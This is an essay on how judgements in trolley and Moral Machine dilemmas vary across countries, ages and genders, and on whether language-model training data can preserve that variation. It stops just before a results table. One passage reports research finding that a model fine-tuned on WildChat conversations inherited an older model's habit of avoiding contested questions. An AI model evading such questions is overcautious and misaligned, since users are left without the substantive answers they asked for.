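# How judgements of life-or-death dilemmas vary with culture and age, and whether AI training data can represent the variation

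## The dilemmas, the people who answer them and the data that models learn from

Moral psychologists study life-and-death choices by describing an invented emergency and asking people to choose between two responses. The best-known examples are the trolley cases, which derive from one that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967 in an essay on abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson and others added variants, and psychologists later adopted the cases because small changes to the story change people's answers a good deal. The answers also differ between countries, between age groups and between men and women. These differences now matter to developers of AI systems, because they train language models on human writing and judgements, and a model that learned from one population may end up serving another.

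### The three trolley cases

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put three cases to 70,000 volunteers. In each, an empty boxcar rolls out of control toward five people, fast enough to kill anyone it hits, and a man in blue stands nearby. Respondents saw a picture of each outcome and answered the question "What should the man in blue do?"

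In Switch, he can divert the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, he can do the same, but the side track curves back toward the five, and they survive only because the boxcar hits the one person and grinds to a halt. In Footbridge, he stands on a bridge beside a large person. If he pushes that person onto the track, the body will slow the boxcar before it reaches the five. (The man in blue is too light to stop it himself, which rules out the heroic answer.)

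In all three dilemmas one person dies and five live, yet people accept the switch more readily than the push. Two differences between Switch and Footbridge probably account for this. First, the death in Switch is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, whereas the death in Footbridge is the means of saving the five, because only the large person's body can stop the boxcar. Second, Footbridge requires personal force, with hands on the victim, and Switch does not. Loop is an intermediate case. No one is pushed, but the plan needs a body on the track, and many people find it hard to say whether the man in blue intends that death or merely foresees it. Acceptance of Loop fell between acceptance of the other two in every country that Awad and colleagues sampled.

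Other dilemmas show the same two differences. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, a validation study of a larger set of stories, respondents refused to do harm more often when it was personal and when the victim's death was instrumental. They also refused more often when the victim would otherwise have lived and when the harm would save only other people. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) found in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* that men and women in Russia and in three English-speaking countries judged harm by action less permissible than the same harm by omission. It is less clear why these features matter. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* points out that personal force might strengthen the reluctance to harm, weaken the inclination to save more people, or do both, and that the answers would look the same in each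 case.

Researchers also ask for judgements in different ways, which makes percentages from different studies hard to compare. Awad and colleagues asked what someone should do. Arutyunova and colleagues had respondents rate the act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked how likely respondents were to act and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. The wording can affect the answer. In one earlier experiment that Jiang and Harvey cite, 85% of people said they would act, while about 65% considered it permissible.

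### Dilemmas about which group to spare

All three trolley cases are sacrificial dilemmas, in which the respondent says whether to harm one person to save several. In a choice-of-victims dilemma, one of two groups must die, and the respondent says which. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used this format on a website where volunteers decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. Each group had one to five characters, who could be young or old, male or female, rich or poor, and in the car or on the crossing.

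The formats measure different things. A sacrificial dilemma keeps the numbers killed and saved constant and tests how people feel about the act of killing, with hardly any attention to who the victims are. In the Moral Machine, somebody dies whatever the respondent does. The software chose at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, so that a general dislike of swerving could not be mistaken for a preference for, say, children. A country's answers to Footbridge therefore do not predict whether its people would spare a child rather than a pensioner.

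### What "utilitarian" and "deontological" mean here

Utilitarians judge an act by the well-being it produces. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. Psychologists borrow these terms to label answers to dilemmas. They call an answer utilitarian if the person accepts the harm because it saves more lives, and deontological if the person rejects the harm even though more people will die.

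The labels do not describe the respondent's philosophy, for two reasons that Gawronski and Ng (2024) give in *Beyond Trolleyology*. The first is that people high in psychopathy give more utilitarian responses, more plausibly because they mind killing less than because they care more about the general good. A trolley case cannot separate these explanations, because the same response both accepts the harm and rejects the norm against killing. The second is that the utilitarian response nearly always requires action. Gawronski and Ng reverse this by imagining that the man on the footbridge is already falling and that a bystander could catch his arm. Inaction now saves the five, and following the norm of protecting people requires action. A respondent who refuses both to push the man and to catch him may simply dislike getting involved.

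To fix this, they write each dilemma in four versions. A norm forbids the action in two versions and demands it in the other two. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. Someone guided only by consequences acts in the two versions where acting does more good than harm, someone guided only by norms acts in the two where the norm demands it, and someone averse to acting refuses in all four. The CNI model estimates a number between 0 and 1 for each tendency (consequences, norms, inaction) from the pattern of answers. Awad and colleagues used the plain trolley cases in their 42 countries, so when fewer people push in one country than in another, the reason could be more respect for the norm, less concern for the outcome or more reluctance to act.

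### The respondent's age and the character's age

"Age effects" can refer to the age of the respondents or the age of the characters in a dilemma. Arutyunova and colleagues report that older respondents gave fewer utilitarian responses, which leaves open whether older people would rather save older victims. The Moral Machine researchers report a strong preference for sparing younger characters, averaged over respondents of every age. Testing whether this preference is weaker among older respondents requires data on the ages of both respondents and characters.

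Whether a survey detects an effect of respondents' age can depend on the question. Diederich, Winkelhage and Wirsik (2011), in *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, interviewed 2,031 adults in Germany, randomly selected to represent the country. One question described a fire in an apartment house with too few medics. The survey found that 28% of respondents would treat the younger casualties before the older ones, and the odds of giving this answer were more than twice as high among respondents aged 18 to 29 as among older respondents, which may reflect a preference for one's own age group. The same respondents also ranked invented patients who differed in age, illness, family situation and other traits, and their age groups did not differ significantly in how they weighed a patient's age.

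### Direction, strength and spread

The statement that two cultures disagree can describe three situations. The groups may differ in direction, with one favouring the young and the other the old. They may differ only in strength, with both favouring the young but one more strongly. Or their averages may be close while individuals within each group disagree widely (within-group spread).

Researchers can confuse the direction of a preference with its strength. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* cites the Moral Machine as evidence that the preference for younger people is reversed in Asian cultures, with older lives valued more. The Moral Machine paper reports only that the preference is "much less pronounced" in its Eastern cluster, a group of countries whose average answers resemble one another. The error may come from a chart in that paper that plots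 the clusters on standardised scores, where a preference weaker than the average country's appears as a negative number. System designers might be able to satisfy a weaker preference for sparing children with a rule that other countries could accept, but they could not satisfy a preference for sparing the old over the young that way.

Majority verdicts are a poor guide to how much countries differ. Suppose that 55% of respondents in one country would push the large person and 45% in another. The majorities disagree, but 90% of respondents could be paired with someone in the other country who gave the same answer. If the figures were 95% and 55%, the majorities would agree, but only 60% of respondents could be paired this way.

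Answers can vary widely within a single country. Diederich and colleagues asked German respondents which of two dying patients should get the only available treatment. About 27% said the younger, 19% said the patient 30 years older, 21% wanted a lottery, 22% did not know and 12% refused to answer. There was no consensus, and a model trained to give the most common answer would reflect the view of about a quarter of the population.

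### How human judgements reach a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Human moral judgements can affect those probabilities at three points in training.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Nobody labels the moral verdicts in this text. It includes sermons, newspaper columns, philosophy papers and forum arguments about trolley problems, roughly in proportion to how much of each the developers collected, so people who write a lot online in widely collected languages influence the model more than people who do not.

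Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply requests paired with example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. If the person who wrote the example about the footbridge thought that pushing is murder, the model moves toward saying so. Models can also write the example answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared two popular sets of examples: Alpaca, which is synthetic, and WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with an older OpenAI model. A small Llama model trained on WildChat became much more neutral about immigration, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca became more supportive. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from the older model's habit of avoiding such questions. If so, the Llama model indirectly learned one company's policy.

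The last route is preference training. A rater, whom the developer pays or invites to judge answers, sees two replies to one request and marks the better one. Some developers train a separate reward model to predict these marks and then push the language model toward replies that score well. Others skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Both methods commonly treat the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is a reply's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If 60% of raters prefer A, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula has no term for who the rater was. If all 60 raters from one country chose A and all 40 from another chose B, the fitted scores would be the same as if each of the 100 raters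 had been torn between the replies, 60 to 40 in favour of A.

How much raters' morals influence a model depends on which replies developers ask them to compare. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data barely changed the positions a model had learned in fine-tuning, because the chosen and rejected replies mostly took the same position. Raters were presumably picking the clearer or more helpful reply. When the researchers built pairs of replies that differed in values, preference training could shift the model's positions.

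When training data contain opposing opinions, the trained model's answers can be more lopsided than the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, and built training sets in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They trained small open models on these sets using five sequences of methods. All five amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. When a group supplied 70% of the examples, the model typically gave that group's answer more than 70% of the time. Letting the model reason before it answered reduced the effect. The study tested political opinions, not life-or-death dilemmas, and it represented each group only by its majority answer, which removed the variation within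 groups before training. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that roughly balanced data are enough to produce a model whose answers look balanced.

### Representative of what?

A deployment context is the place, population and task for which people use a system. To represent that context, training data should contain judgements from people similar to those the system affects, on questions similar to the decisions it makes.

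A driverless car affects everyone on or near the roads where it drives, and that population changes when the car crosses a border. Buyers don't represent it well. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) found that the manoeuvre people preferred depended strongly on whether they judged a crash as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and that they tended to favour protecting themselves. The Moral Machine's researchers say its volunteers probably resemble likely early adopters of the technology, but pedestrians who will never own such a car have at least as much at stake.

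A triage aid, software that helps to rank patients when ventilators or beds run short, is used in a narrower setting, but more than one group's judgements are relevant. Its rankings affect patients, clinicians act on them, and a state or hospital may already have set the criteria. Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025) note in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* that more than half of US states had published ventilator guidelines by May 2020, with substantially different criteria. In their own surveys, 9% of laypeople and 2% of clinicians chose first come, first served as the best policy, while 17% of laypeople and 24% of clinicians would leave the decision to the treating doctors.

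The match between question and task matters as much here. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, an online survey of the British public, large majorities gave treatment to the younger of two patients with equal prospects, except when the patients were 72 and 71, where 65% would toss a coin. Most German respondents to the apartment-fire question declined to give younger casualties priority. These results don't establish a national difference, because the British respondents saw two patients with stated ages and the Germans saw two categories. The German answers also changed with the form of the question. Respondents rejected priority for people of working age when asked in the abstract, but ranked a 43-year-old patient first when choosing between described individuals.

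A chatbot is not tied to one place, and its developer may not know where a user lives. Language is a weak clue. A question in Spanish can come from Madrid or Mexico City, and the Moral Machine put Spain in its Western cluster and the Latin American countries in its Southern one. A car can make only one manoeuvre, so however good their sample of public opinion, its designers need a rule for choosing one action when people disagree. A chatbot can tell the user that people disagree and roughly how they divide, but only if its training data preserved those divisions.

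## The Moral Machine: a worldwide choice experiment with volunteers

Many claims about national differences in whom people would save are based on data from a single website, the Moral Machine, which was eventually available in ten languages. Awad and colleagues opened it in June 2016 and collected the data for their article until December 2017. By then, about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions about what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Most doubts about the results arise because all the visitors chose to take part.

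### How the site built a dilemma

Visitors judged dilemmas in sessions of 13. Each session had two dilemmas for each of six attributes of the characters (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status) and one that the software drew entirely at random. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that, for an age dilemma, the software picked one to five pairs of characters who differed only in age: a boy and a man, a man and an elderly man, a boy and an elderly man, or the female equivalents. It then put the younger member of every pair in one group and the older member in the other. "Young" in the results therefore means "younger", and the younger group sometimes consists entirely of adults.

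The software also varied three further attributes in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, illegally or without any signal. Together the nine attributes allow about 26 million different dilemmas. Visitors saw a picture of each outcome and clicked on the one they preferred. They could open a written description, but the site did not show it by default. (A separate part of the site offered the three trolley cases.)

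The software drew all of these at random, so the effects of other factors, such as a red light, cancel out over millions of dilemmas and leave the effect of age. The design sacrificed some realism, because visitors knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, which no car's sensors could establish.

### What a gap of 0.49 means

The researchers summarised each preference with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the difference between how often respondents spare characters with one value of an attribute and how often they spare characters with the other value, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For age the AMCE is 0.49. Exactly one group survives each age dilemma, so the two probabilities must add up to 1:

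P(younger group survives) + P(older group survives) = 1

P(younger group survives) − P(older group survives) = 0.49

Adding the two lines gives 2 × P(younger group survives) = 1.49, so respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and 1 would mean that everyone always spared the younger group.

The figure depends on which dilemmas people see. The main analysis of age uses only dilemmas that set younger characters against older ones. Awad and colleagues point out that if they had included an equal number of dilemmas with the same age group on both sides, such as children against children, the AMCE would have fallen by about half without any change in people's opinions, because age cannot decide those cases.

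An AMCE does not show how opinion divides, and neither do the scores that developers fit in preference training. The 0.49 could come from respondents who all lean mildly toward the young, or from a population in which a quarter always spare the older group and would firmly oppose a rule that favoured the young.

### Worldwide preferences

Respondents' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and younger characters over older ones. They also favoured people crossing legally over those crossing illegally, executives over homeless people, athletes over large people, and women over men. They had only a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. The AMCE for letting the car stay on course was 0.06, which means a split of 53 to 47.

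The researchers also used the random dilemmas to compare single characters with an ordinary adult man or woman. Respondents most often spared a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. A girl's chance of being spared was 15 percentage points higher than the adult's, and a cat's was 16 points lower. Criminals ranked between dogs and cats.

These results changed little with the order of the dilemmas, the side of the screen on which an outcome appeared, or the device used. Respondents who opened the written description showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures. Some visitors may not have recognised a small icon as a doctor or an athlete. If so, the published figures slightly understate people's preferences.

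### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated all nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They standardised each AMCE by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation, so that the attributes on which countries differ most would not dominate the comparison. They then grouped the countries using Ward's method, which starts with each country as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups. This produced a tree of countries with three large branches.

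The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin American countries, France, and some places that France governs or once governed. Much the same clusters appeared when the researchers kept only the answers of people who looked at the pictures and never opened the text, so translation does not explain the pattern.

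The clusters differ mainly in how strongly respondents held the same preferences. The preferences for younger characters and for characters of higher status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had an unusually strong preference for women and for fit characters, and a much weaker preference than other respondents for humans over pets. Western respondents were more inclined than others to let the car stay on course. Respondents in all three clusters gave about the same weight to whether a character was a pedestrian and whether a character was crossing legally.

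No country came close to an even split between sparing the younger group and sparing the older one. In most countries, the AMCE for age is between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, which means respondents spared the younger group about 70% to 80% of the time.

The clusters also match cultural regions less closely than their names suggest. The researchers compared their tree with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries into nine cultural zones. When they cut the tree into nine groups to match, about 59% of countries fell in a group where their own zone was the most common. Random groupings did far worse, so the resemblance is not an accident, but many groups were mixed. The United States shared a group with Vietnam and Tunisia, Russia with Brazil, and France with Morocco and Mongolia. The choice of algorithm also matters, since on each of two measures of fit, at least one other method beat Ward's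 when the number of clusters was small. A developer can therefore infer rather little about a country from its cluster alone.

### Country characteristics that go with the differences

The researchers then asked which features of a country predict its respondents' choices. The table gives Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means that a country's rank on one measure does not help predict its rank on the other.

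| Country characteristic | Preference on the Moral Machine | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the younger | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per head | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing higher-status characters | 0.41 | 98 |
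| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Overall difference from American choices | 0.49 | 72 |

Awad and colleagues suggest explanations for most of these but do not claim to have proved them. Collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older people, which might weaken the preference for the young. People who live with weak institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment, so they might be more forgiving of jaywalkers. Respondents were less inclined to favour women over men where women's lives are valued less at birth and in health care.

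All of these correlations are moderate. One ranking accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other when ρ is 0.5, and less than a tenth when ρ is 0.3. Awad and colleagues report that the preference for sparing people crossing legally was 3.4 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the rule-of-law index. In a regression across 65 countries, cultural and geographical distance from the United States together explained 18% of the variation in how much a country's choices differed from American ones.

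Some of the country measures also have weaknesses. The individualism scores come from Geert Hofstede's research, which drew largely on IBM employees around the world. For the inequality result, the researchers themselves suggest that well-off people may be overrepresented among the website's visitors, especially in unequal countries. If well-off visitors are also more willing to save executives, the correlation reflects who found the website, and poor people in those countries may not share the preference.

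### Differences between individuals

From October 2016, visitors could fill in a survey after a session. Awad and colleagues analysed the answers of 492,921 people who gave their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. For each characteristic they compared two groups, such as men and women, or the oldest and youngest quarters of respondents, and calculated all nine AMCEs for both. The two groups never had opposite preferences. Men and women both favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly, and older and younger respondents both favoured younger characters.

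The researchers also concluded that individual differences were too small to be essential information for policymakers, but the units they reported are inconsistent. In regressions that included all six characteristics at once, they reported that every effect was below 0.1. They considered two effects most notable. In the printed article, men were "0.06%" less inclined to spare females, and respondents one standard deviation more religious were "0.09%" more inclined to spare humans. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues wrote "0.06 percentage point" for the first effect and gave no unit for the second.

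Neither unit fits the method. The outcome in these regressions was 1 if the respondent chose the generally preferred option and 0 otherwise, so a coefficient of 0.06 means a difference of 0.06 in probability, or 6 percentage points. A rough calculation supports this reading. The survey-takers judged about a million gender dilemmas, so chance alone would produce differences of around 0.1 percentage points between men and women. A true difference of 0.06 points would be too small to distinguish from chance, and the researchers would be unlikely to have singled it out. The effects are most likely 6 percentage points for gender and 9 for religiosity.

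If so, they are modest, but not negligible compared with the differences between countries. When men spare female characters 6 points less often than women do, the AMCEs of the two groups differ by 12 points, because male characters are spared whenever female characters are not. Countries near opposite ends of the range for age differ by about 20 points on the same measure. Whatever the units, no characteristic reversed a preference.

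This does not show that pensioners also favour the young. Most survey-takers were in their twenties or thirties, so the oldest quarter probably included people well below retirement age.

### Who answered, and what reweighting can repair

About 70% of the respondents were men, and most had been to college. They had to have an internet connection, know about the site, and be interested enough in driverless cars or moral puzzles to try it. The site had no Hindi, Bengali or Indonesian version, so many visitors from three of the world's most populous countries had to rely on the pictures or a second language.

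The number of respondents does not correct this. The standard error of the worldwide AMCE for age is 0.0008, which measures only how much the result would vary with another sample of similar volunteers.

Small samples are also a problem for some countries. The smallest national sample had 101 respondents. If each of them completed one session, they judged 202 age dilemmas, which gives a margin of error of at least ±6 percentage points on the share of choices that spared the younger group, and ±12 on the AMCE. The AMCE interval is about as wide as the whole spread between countries. The clustering gave this country the same weight as the one with 448,125 respondents, so the positions of some countries with small samples in the tree may be due to chance.

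Some countries, including the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, supplied more visitors than others, and so had more influence on the worldwide averages. The researchers considered counting every country equally, which would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weighting countries by population, which would let the largest dominate. They regarded each option as defensible and open to criticism, and left the data unweighted.

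Statisticians can partly correct a sample that has the wrong mix of groups by post-stratification, which means reweighting the answers until the mix matches the population's. Take an invented survey in which 60% of under-35s and 40% of everyone else choose some option. If 80% of the sample is under 35, the raw result is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%.

If only 40% of the population is under 35, the result should be

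0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%.

To estimate the population's view from the sample, the researcher weights each respondent by their age group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each respondent under 35 then counts as half a person (0.4 ÷ 0.8) and each older one as three (0.6 ÷ 0.2). This weighting turns the majority for the option into a minority.

Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match the US population. They sorted the survey-takers into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and took each cell's share of the population from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They left out twenty cells that had no respondents, which together held less than 4% of the population. After reweighting, the strongest preferences barely changed, and only the already weak preference for sparing pedestrians changed noticeably.

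The effect is small, as expected if the groups differ by only a few points. With men 6 points less likely than women to spare female characters, moving from a sample that is 70% male to one that is 50% male would raise the overall share sparing female characters by only 1.2 points. The surplus of young men therefore probably did not distort the American results much, to the extent that young men who visit such sites resemble those who do not.

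Reweighting cannot test that last assumption. Suppose the over-35s who took part in the invented survey were unusually keen on new technology, and 40% of them chose the option, but only 22% of all over-35s would. The true figure for the population is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 22%, or about 37%. The reweighted estimate stays at 48%, because the researcher has only the volunteers' answers, and each unusual older volunteer now counts three times. To correct the estimate, the researcher would need data from people who stayed away. Another option is to weight by whatever trait explains both who visits and how they answer, but a census does not record people's interest in driverless cars.

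Comparisons between countries are more vulnerable to self-selection than the worldwide averages, because the kind of person who volunteers may differ from place to place. Visitors from a country where nearly everyone is online are probably more like their compatriots than visitors from a country where few people are. Awad and colleagues argue that their results match established cultural groupings and economic statistics, which careless clicking or chance would not produce. This is a good reason to think that real differences exist, but a weaker reason to trust their measured size, which could be too large or too small. Young graduates in Jakarta and Chicago, for example, might agree with each other more than the general populations of their countries do, in which case the Moral Machine understates the differences. The researchers checked only the American sample against a census, and they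 advise policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer.

### Letting respondents choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine offered only two outcomes per dilemma, a limitation that even a perfect sample would not have fixed. Visitors could save the men or save the women, but could not say that the car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this made people look more willing to discriminate than they are.

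In their main study they recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's mix of age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of a questionnaire. One version forced a choice, such as whether a car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other added the option of treating both groups equally. In the forced-choice version, 87.7% chose to save women. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

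The 87.7% is much more lopsided than anything on the Moral Machine, where even the countries most inclined to favour women had AMCEs of only about 0.3, or 65% of choices. The difference in format may explain this. In a Moral Machine dilemma, someone with a slight preference for saving women might decide by the traffic light or the direction of the car. When the same person is asked only about gender, they have nothing else to go on, so the slight preference decides their answer.

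Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, to address the objection that people liked the third option because it did not mention killing. The reworded option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for jaywalking, 53.1% preferred to spare the people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars they would rather have on the road, and 89.9% preferred one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray also argue that if the site had forced visitors to choose between black and white characters, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

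Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered in *Reply to*, which *Nature* published directly after the criticism. They accept that their visitors could not state a preference for equality. But they argue that a visitor who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided by another factor, and that if millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero.

They also object to the wording of the third option. The first two answers described killing one group to save another, while "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds purely benevolent. The third option could just as accurately have described a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. The second study's more neutral wording had already reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

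Their main evidence comes from data that the original article had left out. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine attributes to show how much it ought to matter, with the midpoint meaning that it should not matter. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians over passengers and staying on course, all of which had been weak preferences in the dilemmas. It was not the most common position for age, the number of lives, humans over pets or crossing legally. The slider responses clearly conflicted with the dilemma choices only on social status. The same visitors who had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas used the slider to say that status should not count. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas had picked up a bias that people would not want a car to act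 on.

The sliders are better evidence than the dilemmas on this point, but they also have faults. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the choices just made, so a visitor who left it alone or moved it only a little would seem to confirm those choices. The researchers found the same pattern when they analysed only the sliders that people had moved, but that analysis still included sliders moved only a little. The slider data also came from the same volunteers as the dilemmas. Bigman and Gray had a better sample, though only from two Western countries.

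The two teams largely agree that most people would not want preferences about gender or status built into a car, but they still disagree about age. A person can consistently choose to save the child when one of two people must die and still oppose a rule that ranks people by age. Diederich and colleagues found a similar split in Germany. Forced choices record only whom people would save, so a model trained on the Moral Machine's 39.6 million decisions would have no data on whether they oppose such a rule.

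## Trolley experiments across countries and in small-scale societies

Countries also differ in how willing people are to kill one person to save five. The evidence includes two very large studies, a survey with random samples, several smaller comparisons of British and Chinese respondents, and fieldwork in villages. In both large studies, people found the same kinds of sacrifice hardest to accept, but there is much less agreement about why some populations accept sacrifice more readily than others.

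### The same order in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues collected their 70,000 respondents' answers to the three trolley cases between June 2017 and March 2019, through a "Classic" mode on the Moral Machine website that showed the cases in random order. The researchers kept only people who answered all three, and only countries with at least 200 such people. Averaged across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and acceptance fell in that order in all 42 countries.

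Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments, had already compared the three cases in 19 countries. According to Awad and colleagues' summary, respondents accepted Switch more often than Loop in 17 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. In the other two countries the difference was reversed, but it could have been due to chance. Those two had a median of only 39 respondents per case, compared with 149 in the 11 countries with significant differences, so the reversals were probably noise.

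Awad and colleagues looked for such noise in their own data by plotting each country's gap between two cases against its sample size. If countries differ only by chance, their gaps should converge as the samples grow. The gap between Switch and Loop converged, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with large samples, so countries probably do differ in how much worse people consider the push.

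The researchers attribute the shared order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. Jiang and Harvey object that the researchers give no evidence for this. A norm common to all 42 societies would also produce the same order. The respondents were more alike than the populations of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. None of the 42 countries is in Africa.

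### Relational mobility

The level of acceptance varies across societies, although the order of the cases stays the same. Awad and colleagues tried to explain this variation with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones.

Where relational mobility is low, people tend to keep the same friends and associates for life. They are more cautious socially because anyone they alienate is hard to replace. Endorsing a sacrifice is a social risk, because in experiments people place less trust in someone who endorses one and are less likely to choose that person as a partner. People in low-mobility societies should therefore endorse sacrifice less often, either because they hide the opinion or because social pressure keeps them from forming it.

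Awad and colleagues acknowledge two weak points in this argument. Researchers had shown the loss of trust only in Western societies, where mobility is high. Mobility could also have the opposite effect, because where people can easily change partners, they compete to be chosen and so might take more care to seem trustworthy. Respondents in countries with higher mobility endorsed sacrifice more, which supports the original prediction.

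| Case | Correlation with relational mobility, 23 countries | 95% confidence interval | Correlation, Asian countries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.67 | 0.36 to 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Loop | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Footbridge | 0.64 | 0.32 to 0.83 | 0.93 |

Only 23 of the 42 countries had a relational mobility score. Among them, mobility accounts for between 31% and 45% of the variation in acceptance, depending on the case, but the intervals are wide enough that the relationship could be much weaker or stronger. The result also depends heavily on the Asian countries, which make up most of the lower half of the mobility scale, while the others cluster at high mobility and high acceptance. The p-values reported for the Asian correlations correspond to a sample of six countries. With so few, anything that rises and falls with mobility would produce nearly the same correlation.

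The relationship held when the researchers controlled for individualism, income and religiosity, but 23 countries is a small sample for separating four explanations. The correlation is also as strong for Switch as for Footbridge. Four in five respondents accept Switch, so accepting it is very unlikely to be an unpopular opinion in most of these countries. The figures would look much the same if people in low-mobility societies were simply more reluctant to intervene.

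### How the choice of countries exaggerates the East–West gap

Earlier researchers often compared the United States with China or Japan, and found that the Asian respondents were less willing to sacrifice one person. Awad and colleagues found this too, but in a larger set of countries. Their results suggest the comparison is misleading, because among the countries they studied, the United States was the most accepting of the sacrifice in the Americas, while Japan, Taiwan and China were the least accepting in Asia.

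Suppose acceptance ranges from 60% to 80% in Western countries and from 40% to 70% in Eastern ones, with averages of 70% and 55%. The gap between the averages is 15 points, but a researcher who compared the most accepting Western country with the least accepting Eastern one would report a gap of 40. Many Eastern countries would also be more accepting than some Western ones. A developer who used Chinese data to adjust a model for "Asian" users would therefore probably misrepresent judgements in several Asian countries.

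### A replication in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated two American experiments that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2009. A journal accepted their plan, including the hypotheses and main analyses, before they had results. The 140 participating laboratories, in 45 countries, recruited people from university pools and online platforms, and 27,502 people finished the survey.

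Each participant judged one trolley case and then a version of it set on a speedboat, rating the action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The first experiment isolated the effect of personal force. A workman with a heavy backpack stands on a footbridge, and his weight would stop the trolley. A bystander named Joe either pushes him off with a pole or hits a switch that opens a trapdoor under him. His death is the means of saving the five people in both versions, so any difference in ratings must come from the push.

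The second experiment tested force and intention together. Intention here means that the plan works only if the victim's body stops the trolley. Participants judged Switch, Loop, Footbridge or a fourth case, in which Joe must run across a narrow bridge to reach a switch and knocks a workman off on the way. Joe uses force, but his plan would also work if the bridge were empty. Greene and colleagues had found that the two features interacted, with force lowering people's ratings more when the plan also depended on the victim.

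Bago and colleagues excluded about 81% of participants. They removed people who answered carelessly, found the material confusing, had technical problems, were not native speakers of the survey's language, or could not say afterwards what had happened in the dilemma. They also removed anyone who already knew dilemmas of this kind, who made up 53% of the sample.

They measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. They treated values above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, values below 0.1 as strong evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive. The table gives the trolley results after all exclusions, with countries grouped into the Moral Machine's three clusters.

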